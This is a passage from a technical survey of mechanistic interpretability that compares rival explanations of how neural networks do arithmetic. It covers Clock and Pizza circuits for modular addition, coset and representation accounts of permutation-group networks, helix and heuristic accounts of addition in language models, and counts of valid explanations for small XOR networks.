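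∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos w(a + b − c)

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, as in numerical integration. Yip and colleagues used this to bound the layer's error from its weights, without running all the inputs. Their account is more detailed than the Pizza, because it explains a step that is only named in the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues gave a different, two-term formula as an example of doubling, |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, but noted that real networks use something more complicated.

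He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases in networks without attention that add modulo 23. When they replaced the trained neurons' activation function, max(0, x), with |x| or x², accuracy stayed at 100%, but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, which is chance. This happens because max(0, x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part cancels across evenly spread phases. The intervention confirms the absolute-value step that both the Pizza and integration accounts rely on.

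He and colleagues also worked out what all the frequencies do together. If the neurons compute x², the distance factor in the Pizza's logit is squared, and the result splits into three cosines:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c) = ½ cos w(a + b − c) + ¼ cos w(2a − c) + ¼ cos w(2b − c)

Their networks use all eleven frequencies available modulo 23. If these contribute equally, each of the three cosines, summed over the frequencies, produces a spike at one candidate answer. For 3 + 5, the largest spike is at 8, with false spikes half as high at 6 and 10. This description is coarser than a list of the clusters because the clusters' scores add up to the spikes, but one cannot recover each cluster's contribution from the spikes.

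### A template that covers both

All these accounts start with numbers placed on a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains why training might favour a circle. For addition modulo 97, the layout that best separates the answers needs 96 dimensions but improves the loss only slightly. The usual penalty on large weights favours a circle, which needs only two dimensions.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the accounts also share an algorithm, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us add modulo 12 by adding modulo 4 and modulo 3 separately. For 7 + 10, the remainders modulo 4 are 3 and 2, which add to 1, and the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 1, which add to 2. The only number from 0 to 11 with remainder 1 modulo 4 and remainder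 2 modulo 3 is 5, which equals 17 modulo 12.

A neuron can compute with remainders in this way if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. For example, a neuron at frequency 11 modulo 66 repeats every six numbers, so it responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, which form a coset. There are no useful cosets modulo 59, but a neuron still responds similarly to neighbours on its circle. At frequency 17 these neighbours differ by 7, because 7 × 17 is 119, one more than twice 59. A neuron that responds to 10 therefore responds almost as strongly to 3 and 17. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset.

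In this account, a typical neuron has two offsets, s and t. Its input is cos w(a − s) + cos w(b − t), and its weight on candidate c follows cos w(c − s − t). If s is 10 and t is 20, a neuron at frequency 17 responds most strongly when a is near 10 on that frequency's circle (3, 10 or 17) and b is near 20 (13, 20 or 27). It then raises the scores of candidates near 30 (23, 30 and 37). Neurons with other offsets cover the rest of the circle. Under the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the answer is where the approximate cosets overlap.

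The number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n (O(log n)). By their theorem, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for n = 59, and twelve for n = 1,000,000. Enough here means at least an even chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by a tenth of the number of frequencies. The number of frequencies in trained transformers and other networks with learned embeddings closely follows a logarithmic curve. However, networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings use about n/2 frequencies, such as eleven when n = 23.

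A Pizza neuron is one with equal offsets, and its doubled output phase is s + t. According to McCracken and colleagues, the first-layer neurons of networks with ordinary attention fit the same formula, so the supposed Clock networks fit the template too. The template also allows other waveforms. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves also add perfectly once they are wide enough, and a square wave amounts to an approximate coset with sharp edges.

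The main evidence for the template is that these curves fit the neurons well across many architectures and training settings, and that networks usually keep their accuracy when the fitted curves replace the neurons. This intervention tests only whether the curves are good enough on ordinary inputs. An interchange intervention would be a stronger test, because it would check whether the output changes as predicted when one frequency cluster takes its activations from a different input.

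The template could not predict the result of such a swap anyway, because it doesn't specify how strongly each frequency counts or how that strength varies with a − b. Without those details, it does not define a single function from its variables to the output, so it is a family of algorithms and not yet an abstraction of any network. Two accounts in the family can contradict each other. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may be "very different". The family can still be tested, for instance by checking which frequencies networks learn. Those trained modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as the analogy with the theorem suggests they should.

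### The same disc in both networks

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) re-analysed a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Its authors, who include all five from the previous paper, collected the inputs to the hidden neurons for one frequency cluster in each network, over all 3,481 pairs of numbers. If attention had already added the angles, pairs with the same sum would coincide and the data would form a circle of 59 points. Instead, in both networks, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance and the pairs filled the Pizza's disc of midpoints.

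They also proved that if the two offsets of each neuron are equal, the cluster's inputs depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives a disc. If the offsets vary independently, all four coordinates matter, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, where every pair has its own place. The disc is a projection of this torus. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together learn the torus. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network whose neurons have independent offsets also gives the right sum with near certainty if it has enough neurons.

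Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and compared the distributions of where their neurons respond most strongly. Networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention were about 0.03 apart on a standard distance measure, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the networks with side-by-side embeddings. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

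The theorem gives this conclusion little support because it assumes that each neuron receives one term in a plus one term in b, which rules out products from the start. The case against the Clock therefore rests on the measurements, which are strong evidence that attention does not give the hidden layer a finished sum of angles. But Nanda and colleagues did not say that it does. In their account, attention and the hidden layer together produce cos w(a + b). A hidden layer that doubles the angle of a midpoint also produces cos w(a + b), multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the origin.

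If both networks contain the same disc, the measurements that separated Model A from Model B need another explanation. Distance irrelevance is the easier one to explain because it depends on the sum over all frequencies. Each circle's contribution varies with a − b, but if the circles are weakest at different values of a − b, the total hardly varies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find that networks with ordinary attention range widely on this measure, partly because their frequencies complement one another to different degrees. A value of 0.85 can therefore come from several discs without a Clock.

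The difference in gradient symmetricity is harder to dismiss. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the two attention architectures as very close under all metrics, but they report a difference of 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, which they label very strong, compared with 0.21 on distance irrelevance. They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry an additional term in a + b, so attention does multiply a little. Such a term could add less than 1% to the variance of the neurons' inputs and still alter the gradients noticeably. Gradients also reflect changes that move an embedding off the circle, where no actual input puts it.

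The single-circle result is even harder to explain, because Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b even when no other circle was left to compensate. Perhaps the small product term decides the answer near the centre of the disc, where the midpoint is too weak to decide it. If so, the network would be mostly a Pizza with a slight Clock-like correction, and neither pure account would be right.

An interchange intervention could test this directly. Suppose an idealised network has three equally weighted circles at frequencies 17, 3 and 44, the main ones in Model A. The base input is 0 + 0, and the source input is 38 + 28, which is 7 modulo 59. On the frequency-3 circle, 38 and 28 are nearly opposite each other. We copy the output of the frequency-3 cluster from the source run into the base run. In a Clock network, the copied output supports 7 at full strength. The score of 7 rises to 2.18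 and that of 0 drops to 1.38, so the answer changes to 7. In a Pizza network, the copied output has only 2.7% of its full strength, so the answer remains 0.

The question is still open in work from 2026. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) presents the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms for the same task but also cites the template as having unified them. Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many learning rules and tested which formula the logits follow. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for the main rules they compared, and adding the Pizza's terms to the Clock's barely improved the fit. These results exclude the Pizza. However, the networks take the two inputs side by side, the arrangement that produces a torus, and a torus can lead to the same logits, so logits alone do not show where in the network the angles were combined.

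### Sorting the accounts into pairs

Much of the dispute disappears once we ask which network each account describes, and which part of it.

| Accounts | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza in Model A, Clock in Model B | Different networks | Both could be true; they would then count against convergence |
| Clock with angles added before the hidden layer, disc of midpoints, in one network | Conflicting | They disagree about what the hidden layer receives |
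| Pizza, numerical integration | Nested | Integration adds how the hidden layer doubles the angle |
| All clusters together, one spike with two false spikes | Nested | The spikes are the sum of the clusters' scores |
| Disc, torus | Different networks | A network's first layer has one or the other |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, Clock or Pizza | Family and member | The template leaves out details needed to predict a swap |
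| Two frequency clusters in one network | Incomparable | Each leaves out what the other describes |

The Clock and the Pizza conflict when they describe the same network, at least if the Clock includes the claim that attention adds the angles. They are therefore not an example of one network implementing two non-nested algorithms.

Without that claim, the Clock is nearly a coarser version of the Pizza. If we keep the direction of the doubled midpoint and ignore its distance from the centre, we get the rule "find the angle of the sum and score each candidate against it". With one frequency and an odd modulus, this rule always predicts the Pizza's answer, because the distance is never zero. With several frequencies, the distances determine how much each circle counts, and the rule mispredicts the results of some interventions, including the swap with 38 + 28.

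### Frequency clusters as partial accounts

The frequency clusters are the clearest incomparable descriptions in these networks. For addition modulo 66, a cluster at frequency 11 depends only on remainders modulo 6, and a cluster at frequency 6 depends only on remainders modulo 11. Neither remainder determines the other, as with the remainders modulo 4 and modulo 6 in the twelve-state counter.

With a prime modulus such as 59, however, every circle has a separate point for each number, so the exact position of the sum on one circle determines its position on all the others. The clusters group the numbers differently only if we read positions with limited precision. Frequency 17 then groups 0 with 7 and 52, frequency 3 groups it with 20 and 39, and frequency 44 groups it with 4 and 55. Limited precision is realistic because each circle's scores barely separate neighbouring points.

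Interventions distinguish the clusters even at full precision. Suppose that in the idealised network with three circles, the base is again 0 + 0 and the source is 33 + 33, which is also 7 modulo 59. The Clock and the Pizza give the same results here because the two source numbers are equal. Copying the frequency-17 cluster from the source leaves the answer at 0, because 7 is next to 0 on that circle. Copying the frequency-3 cluster changes the answer, because 7 is 21 steps from 0 there. We can define one algorithm with a variable for only the frequency-17 cluster and another with a variable for only the frequency-3 cluster, each computing everything else directly from the inputs. Neither is therefore an abstraction of the other, but the network implements both, as with the left-only and right-only algorithms for the equality task.

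The clusters in trained networks seem nearly independent. Zhong and colleagues traced the weights of one Pizza network without attention and found that most hidden units served a single circle, with little interference between circles. But no single cluster comes close to doing the whole task. In the reference networks that Sager and colleagues trained modulo 31, keeping only the two strongest of the fifteen frequencies gave 23% accuracy, and reaching 97% required eight.

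The common refinement of the partial accounts is the full list of clusters and the rule that their scores are added. This refinement is a good explanation because the clusters are all of one kind and work in parallel, whereas the common refinement of the XOR algorithms was no simpler than the raw input. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, five circles account for 12,769 sums.

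## Rival accounts of other arithmetic networks and of language models

Addition modulo 113 combines elements of a group, which is a set of operations that one can carry out in sequence and undo. The shuffles, or permutations, of a row of cards form another group, because one shuffle followed by a second has the same effect as some single shuffle. Researchers train small networks to name that single shuffle from the two. The order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition. Five cards have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to combine.

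Every permutation of a set of cards is even or odd, depending on the number of swaps that produces it. Knowing this about two permutations is enough to know it about their combination. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) note in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that for five or more cards, no other subgroup allows this kind of simplification. The exact groupings therefore form a single order, from the full permutation to whether it is even or odd to no information at all. As with addition modulo a prime, rival accounts of these networks have to differ about the steps of the calculation.

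### Multiplying matrices

If we label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, each permutation of three cards corresponds to a way of moving the triangle onto itself. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) matches the three even permutations with rotations and the three odd ones with reflections. Each of these moves can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such an assignment of matrices is a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones.

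Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use this fact. The network looks up a matrix for each input, and its hidden layer multiplies the two matrices. The output layer then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For the correct candidate, this product is the identity matrix, whose trace is 2. The two candidates that differ from the correct one by a rotation score −1, and the three that differ by a reflection score 0. In modular addition the matrices are all rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

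Their main evidence comes from a five-card network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It used two of the six non-trivial irreducible representations, one that records only whether a permutation is even or odd and one made of 4 × 4 matrices. Its embeddings occupied 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, which matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus the single number for even or odd. The trace formula for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the hidden-layer directions that carried the combined 4 × 4 matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

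However, the combined matrix accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons for this representation. The separate matrices of the two inputs accounted for most of the rest. Chughtai and colleagues also did not work out how the neurons perform the multiplication. Across 50 training runs, the networks learned different sets of representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes the set a network learns as something researchers discover only after training.

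### Checking where a card went

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found a different algorithm. Suppose we want to know whether two shuffles in a row move the card in position 1 to position 3. The first shuffle moves that card to some position m, and the second moves the card in some position n to position 3. The card from position 1 therefore ends up in position 3 exactly when m equals n.

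A neuron can test this by receiving m from one input and −n from the other and computing max(0, m − n). It fires when m is larger than n, and a second neuron with the signs reversed fires when n is larger. If either fires, the card went somewhere else, so the output layer lowers the score of every candidate permutation that moves the card from position 1 to position 3. With three cards there are nine such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, and only the correct permutation loses no points on any of them.

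A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the shuffles that leave card 1 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. For example, all the permutations that send a given card to a given place form a coset. The permutations of five cards have 156 subgroups, and the networks used several kinds.

Stander and colleagues compared how much each neuron's inputs varied within the cosets of a subgroup with how much they varied overall. In 128 five-card networks and 100 six-card networks, more than 99% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup, and for most neurons they hardly varied there. In the median five-card network, accuracy stayed at 100% after the researchers removed the 42 neurons that fitted the pattern least.

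They also argued that the matrix account was wrong. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except to distinguish even from odd, where each matrix is 1 or −1. Neurons that shared a coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%. Neurons that shared only a type of subgroup often used the same representation, but the correlation between their output weights was about zero. Replacing max(0, x) with |x| also lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this because |m − n| tests for equality in one step, but they said the matrix account does not predict it.

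The last argument turned out to be weak, because the interventions tested features that several algorithms share. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. These networks cannot use exact cosets because 53 is prime, though this does not rule out approximate ones. The interventions still had the same effects. Using |x| lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045, and reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm.

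### One triangle for both accounts

Wu and colleagues found that the two earlier teams had noticed different properties of the same neurons. In the triangle example, each corner has a height along any fixed direction in the plane. For one choice of direction, the three heights are proportional to 1, 0 and −1. In the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, a neuron works as in the card test, but uses the heights of corners m and n instead of the position numbers. Its inputs are constant on cosets because they depend only on where one corner goes. They are also combinations of the entries of a single representation's matrices, because those matrices move the corners.

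Wu and colleagues call a set of points a ρ-set if the matrices only shuffle the points among themselves. For five cards, the simplest ρ-set has five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of points, and all of these neurons measure heights along the same direction. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input function has both of the earlier properties exactly when it has this form.

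Two of the representations for five cards use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one of them much more often than the other. The combined account also explains this difference, which neither earlier account did. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

The algebra shows why the matrix account fitted so well. If A and B are the matrices of the two inputs, the ρ-set formula compares each candidate with A·Z·B, where Z is a fixed matrix that depends on the chosen direction. The account of Chughtai and colleagues would be exact if Z were a multiple of the identity, but it is not in the three-card case with heights 1, 0 and −1. There, the correct candidate scores 2, the two that differ from it by a rotation score −1 each, and the three that differ by a reflection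 score ½, ½ and −1. The trace formula gives the same scores for the correct candidate and the rotations but 0 for each reflection, and it explains 80% of the variance in the ρ-set scores. A fit of 84.8% therefore does not show that a network computes A·B. Part of A·Z·B lies along A·B, which would explain why removing that part did so much damage.

The two earlier accounts disagree about whether the hidden layer produces the plain product, but their observations about individual neurons are compatible. The ρ-set account is more detailed than both sets of observations because it also describes how the neurons fit together. However, it covers only about half of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained. In many of the others, the direction varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of points were missing, although both earlier properties still held.

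### Ranking explanations by what they prove

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning them into proofs. They wrote programs, called verifiers, that take a network's weights and an explanation and return a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. One valid verifier ignores the explanation and runs the network on all 14,400 pairs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes longest. Another always returns zero. A useful explanation lets a verifier prove a high bound in less time than running every pair.

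The ρ-set verifier first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and finds the margin by which its correct answer beats the runner-up. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could stray from the idealised ones. If the margin is 10 and the relevant scores can stray by at most 4 in total, the real network must be right. If they could stray by 12, the verifier cannot guarantee that the real network is right. The method is fast because the idealised network treats every pair of inputs alike, so one run gives the margin for all of them.

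On 100 five-card networks, running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave an accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed a mean accuracy of 50.4%, with most results close to either 100% or zero. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The coset verifier guaranteed zero for all 100, because the coset account does not specify which numbers the neurons assign to each coset and the verifier had to assume unfavourable ones. The matrix account leaves the multiplication as a black box, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful bound from it either.

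A bound of this kind can rank rival explanations because a false explanation cannot improve it. A false explanation leads to an idealised network that differs from the real one, which weakens the guarantee. A vague explanation also weakens the guarantee, because the verifier has to allow for every possibility left open. Wu and colleagues think interventions have the opposite strength, since they can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one may only mean that the verifier is poor.

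The ranking measures completeness more than truth. "The network tracks whether the result is even or odd" is true of all of Stander and colleagues' networks, but it leaves 60 candidates for every answer, so it would guarantee almost nothing about accuracy. Two true descriptions that do not nest can both score zero even when their common refinement scores 100%.

Later work on these networks still uses the language of representations. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends it to multiplication modulo square-free numbers such as 6. The numbers modulo 6 do not form a group under multiplication because some have no inverse. For example, no multiple of 2 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6.

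### Numbers on a helix

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have again proposed accounts of how they do it that seem incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

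They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and its positions on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle traces a helix. It needs nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle with period 100 give the approximate size.

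To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on one sum and overwrote the activations for the first number with the helix point for a different number. This raised the score of the correct answer to the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the full activations. A standard nine-dimensional summary of the activations, fitted without assuming a helix, gave a rise of 6.13. Scrambling the order of the numbers before fitting the helix removed the effect.

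According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention copies the helices of both numbers to the final position, where layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They call this a Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they note that a Pizza-like method is also possible. Their evidence supports the claim that the model turns two helices into a helix for the sum, but it does not settle which trigonometric computation the model uses to do so.

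### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They found that many individual neurons in the later layers follow simple rules. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons follow different rules, such as responding when the first number is even. Each neuron raises the correct answer's score slightly, and together they make it the highest.

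In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a rule, although they counted any overlap above 60% between the rule and the neuron's most active inputs as a match. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covers, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation.

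### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku lead to an answer. Features are patterns of activation that researchers can label. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features combine approximate values to get a total of around 92. Others use only the last digits, 6 and 9, and indicate that the answer ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

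The last-digit path corresponds to addition modulo 10, which is an exact abstraction of addition. The rough-size path cannot be exact in the same way. For example, 30 + 50 and 39 + 59 both add a number in the thirties to one in the fifties, but the sums are 80 and 98. An estimate that is off by less than five is still enough to identify the sum once the last digit is known, because only one number that close to the estimate ends in that digit. Neither path determines what the other computes, so accounts of the two are incomparable, like accounts of two frequency clusters.

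*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes such paths as complementary parts of one "coalitional computation", not distinct circuits for addition. This is the same idea as the common refinement. The paper also argues that cases like this undermine the expectation that successful performance rests on a single privileged mechanism. They undermine it only if "mechanism" means one path, since the two paths and the step that joins them also form a single mechanism.

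### How the accounts of language models fit together

| Account | Models | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix and Clock | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | Overwriting activations with helix points | 86% of the effect of the full activations, in GPT-J |
| Heuristic neurons | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B | Switching off neurons rule by rule | Accuracy falls by 29 points on the problems a rule covers, in Llama3-8B |
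| Rough size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tracing features prompt by prompt | Two parallel paths |

The helix percentage measures how well nine numbers can replace a representation, and the heuristics percentage measures the damage from removing some of the neurons that use that representation. They are not shares of a single total, so both can be high in the same model. Because the tracing method covers one prompt at a time, it does not by itself give a comparable percentage.

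The helix and the heuristics mostly describe different parts of the computation. We would expect a neuron to respond to even numbers if it reads the circle with period 2, and a neuron that responds to a range of numbers could be reading the line or the circle with period 100. Nikankin and colleagues say that their heuristics rely on such periodic features. The accounts would nest if the rule-following neurons in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J jointly produced the helix for the sum, because the heuristics would then show how the model carries out a step that the Clock account identifies but does not explain.

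The two accounts conflict if "bag" means that each neuron works from the original numbers, independently of the others. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, later neurons depend on a sum computed by earlier ones. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which gives its own layer-by-layer account of addition in LLaMA-3-8B, presents the two as opposed, one algorithmic and the other heuristic.

Claude's two paths fit both accounts. The helix encodes a number's last digit and approximate size, and a feature for "6 and 9, so the answer ends in 5" is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense. But the studies do not share a model, so the resemblance is evidence that different networks converge on similar methods, but cannot show that the descriptions nest within one network.

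GPT-J's errors also fit both accounts. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. We would expect this if the last-digit path worked and the rough-size path was slightly off. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain the same errors by a strong pattern in the model's final scores that repeats every ten numbers. They also found that adding along a line fitted to GPT-J's number representations would get fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, so the model needs more than the line.

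Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They also noticed that the Llama3-8B neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study behaved differently from those they had found in GPT-J. They thought Llama3.1-8B likely uses a modified algorithm, but did not investigate further.

In 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild* returned to Llama3.1-8B with questions such as which month comes six months after August. It found that the model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model represents the months on a circle, which suggests that it adds modulo 12 on that circle. Here the two accounts did conflict, and the study ruled out the second.

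Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* shows a model doing ordinary addition on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 5 adds 1 and 3 to get 4, the circle with period 10 also gives 4, and the circle with period 2 gives 0, for even. The sums modulo 2 and modulo 5 are incomparable descriptions, and the sum modulo 10 is their coarsest common refinement. All three results fit 4 as well as 14, so the model needs further information about size. Goodfire tested the circles by pushing the activations along all of them together, at many times their natural strength. This is causal evidence, but from states the model would not normally reach.

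Most of these experiments use answers short enough for the model to produce in one step. For longer answers, a model that writes from left to right must choose the first digit before it has written the digits that might carry into it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, report that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 256, this is not enough to choose the first digit of 403, because the tens add up to 9 and produce a carry only when the 1 carried from the units is added. A model could use this heuristic for carrying under any of the accounts of how it adds small numbers.

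GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are well suited to testing the helix account against the heuristics account, since both teams studied them. Suppose GPT-J is computing 36 + 41, and after layer 18 we replace the period-2, period-5 and period-10 circles in its helix for the sum with those from a run on 20 + 33. The helix now encodes a last digit of 3 instead of 7, but its approximate size stays near 77. If the later neurons use the helix for the sum, the answer should become 73. If they work directly from 36 and 41, it should stay at 77. Neither Kantamneni and Tegmark nor Nikankin and colleagues ran this experiment.

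## How many explanations pass when all are counted

The rival accounts of arithmetic networks are the ones that researchers happened to think of, and others might fit the same networks equally well. Counting them all requires trying every candidate, which is feasible only for tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues did this to test whether explanations are identifiable, a term they borrowed from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity criteria.

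### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two binary inputs and two small hidden layers to compute XOR and other logic gates. When each hidden layer has three neurons, a computer can list every subnetwork (every choice of neurons and connections to keep) and every way of assigning the steps of a short formula to neurons.

An explanation has to specify an algorithm and where in the network it runs, and researchers can start with either. If they start with the location, they look for a subnetwork that computes the right answers by itself. They then interpret it by choosing, for each neuron, a threshold for counting its activation as 0 or 1 and a logic gate that produces this value from the values in the previous layer. Méloux and colleagues counted a subnetwork as perfect if it made no errors, and an interpretation as perfect if its gates and thresholds fitted the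 activations consistently.

Researchers who start with the algorithm write down a formula for XOR and look for neurons that carry each of its intermediate steps. Here, a perfect explanation is a mapping with an IIA of 1. Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal mappings, which use no more neurons than they need.

### The counts

One XOR network had 85 perfect subnetworks, each with 535.8 perfect interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total. A search that started from the algorithm, with only two candidate formulas, found 159 perfect minimal mappings. Fewer than 2% of the networks in the study had exactly one.

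As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the subnetwork-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search.

Changes to training did not make explanations unique. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect subnetworks from 52 to 29, but the average number of interpretations per subnetwork rose from 2,270 to 16,400. The number of mappings hardly changed. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate, so passing these tests does not show that training built the algorithm.

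### Sorting 24 interpretations

Méloux and colleagues count the explanations that pass but don't sort them into nested, incomparable and conflicting ones. Their appendices, however, contain some complete lists for one small XOR network, and these are short enough to sort by hand. The network has 59 perfect subnetworks, with 114,230 interpretations in total. One of the subnetworks, with two neurons in each hidden layer, has 24 interpretations.

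In 12 of the 24, the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR (the negation of OR). In the other 12, the gates are swapped. The first neuron can be read as either gate because its activation has three levels, much like Shagrir's three-level gate: above 0.321 for the input 00, below −0.003 for 11, and in between for 01 and 10. With the threshold at 0.321, only 00 counts as 1, which gives NOR. With the threshold at −0.003, everything except 11 counts as 1, which gives NAND.

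Because later neurons respond to the first neuron, an intervention can help decide between the readings. Suppose we run the subnetwork on 01 but replace the first neuron's activation with the one it has on 00. If the neuron computes NAND, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. If it computes NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1. Under that reading the second neuron computes NAND and is already 1, so both neurons now have the values they take on 00, and the output should change to 0. Only one of these outcomes can occur, so at least twelve of the 24 interpretations are false as causal claims.

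Many of the remaining differences involve combinations of values that never occur on ordinary inputs. For example, suppose one neuron in the second layer is 1 when the two bits are equal and the other is 1 when they differ, so that exactly one of them is 1 on any input. The output gate could copy the second neuron, negate the first, or combine the two in either of two ways, and all four versions are on the list. Swapping activations can make both neurons 1 or both 0, and the four gates each give a different pair of outputs for these two cases.

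If we apply such swaps to the whole list, at most two of the 24 interpretations can be exact. If two are, they differ only in how they interpret a neuron that has no effect on the output. Perhaps none is exact, because the later neurons may use all three levels. In that case, a better candidate would be a description that gives each hidden neuron three values, for inputs with no 1s, one 1 or two 1s. All 24 interpretations can be computed from it.

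Most of the 24 therefore disappear because they conflict with one another, and few because they nest. They all passed because the criterion for interpretations does not test combinations that only an intervention can produce. This weakness also helps explain the large totals, since the numbers of choices left open for each neuron multiply together.

### The same algorithm in two places

For the same network, the algorithm-first search tested 56 formulas. Four passed, with twelve mappings in total. These mappings amount to six descriptions, because half of them differ from the other half only by swapping 0 and 1.

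Two of the six descriptions use the simple OR/AND algorithm. Both place AND in the middle neuron of the first hidden layer, but one places OR in the left neuron and the other in the right. Méloux and colleagues call such a pair incompatible, which is correct here. Suppose the left and middle neurons are set to their activations on input 00, and the right neuron to its activation on input 01. If the left neuron carries OR, OR is 0 and the output should be 0. If the right neuron carries OR, OR is 1 and AND is 0, so the output should be 1. The three neurons make up the whole layer, so their activations determine the output and at most one of the placements can be exact.

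The other four descriptions belong to a longer algorithm that uses both outer neurons and gives 1 only if both indicate that at least one bit is 1. If we run the network on 00 but replace the left neuron's activation with its value from 01, this algorithm predicts 0, while the simple algorithm with OR in the left neuron predicts 1. IIA is calculated from swaps like this, so the two algorithms can't both have an IIA of 1, and at most four of the six descriptions can be exact. Since the list includes both algorithms as valid, either it contains an error or the search used a looser test than the published definition.

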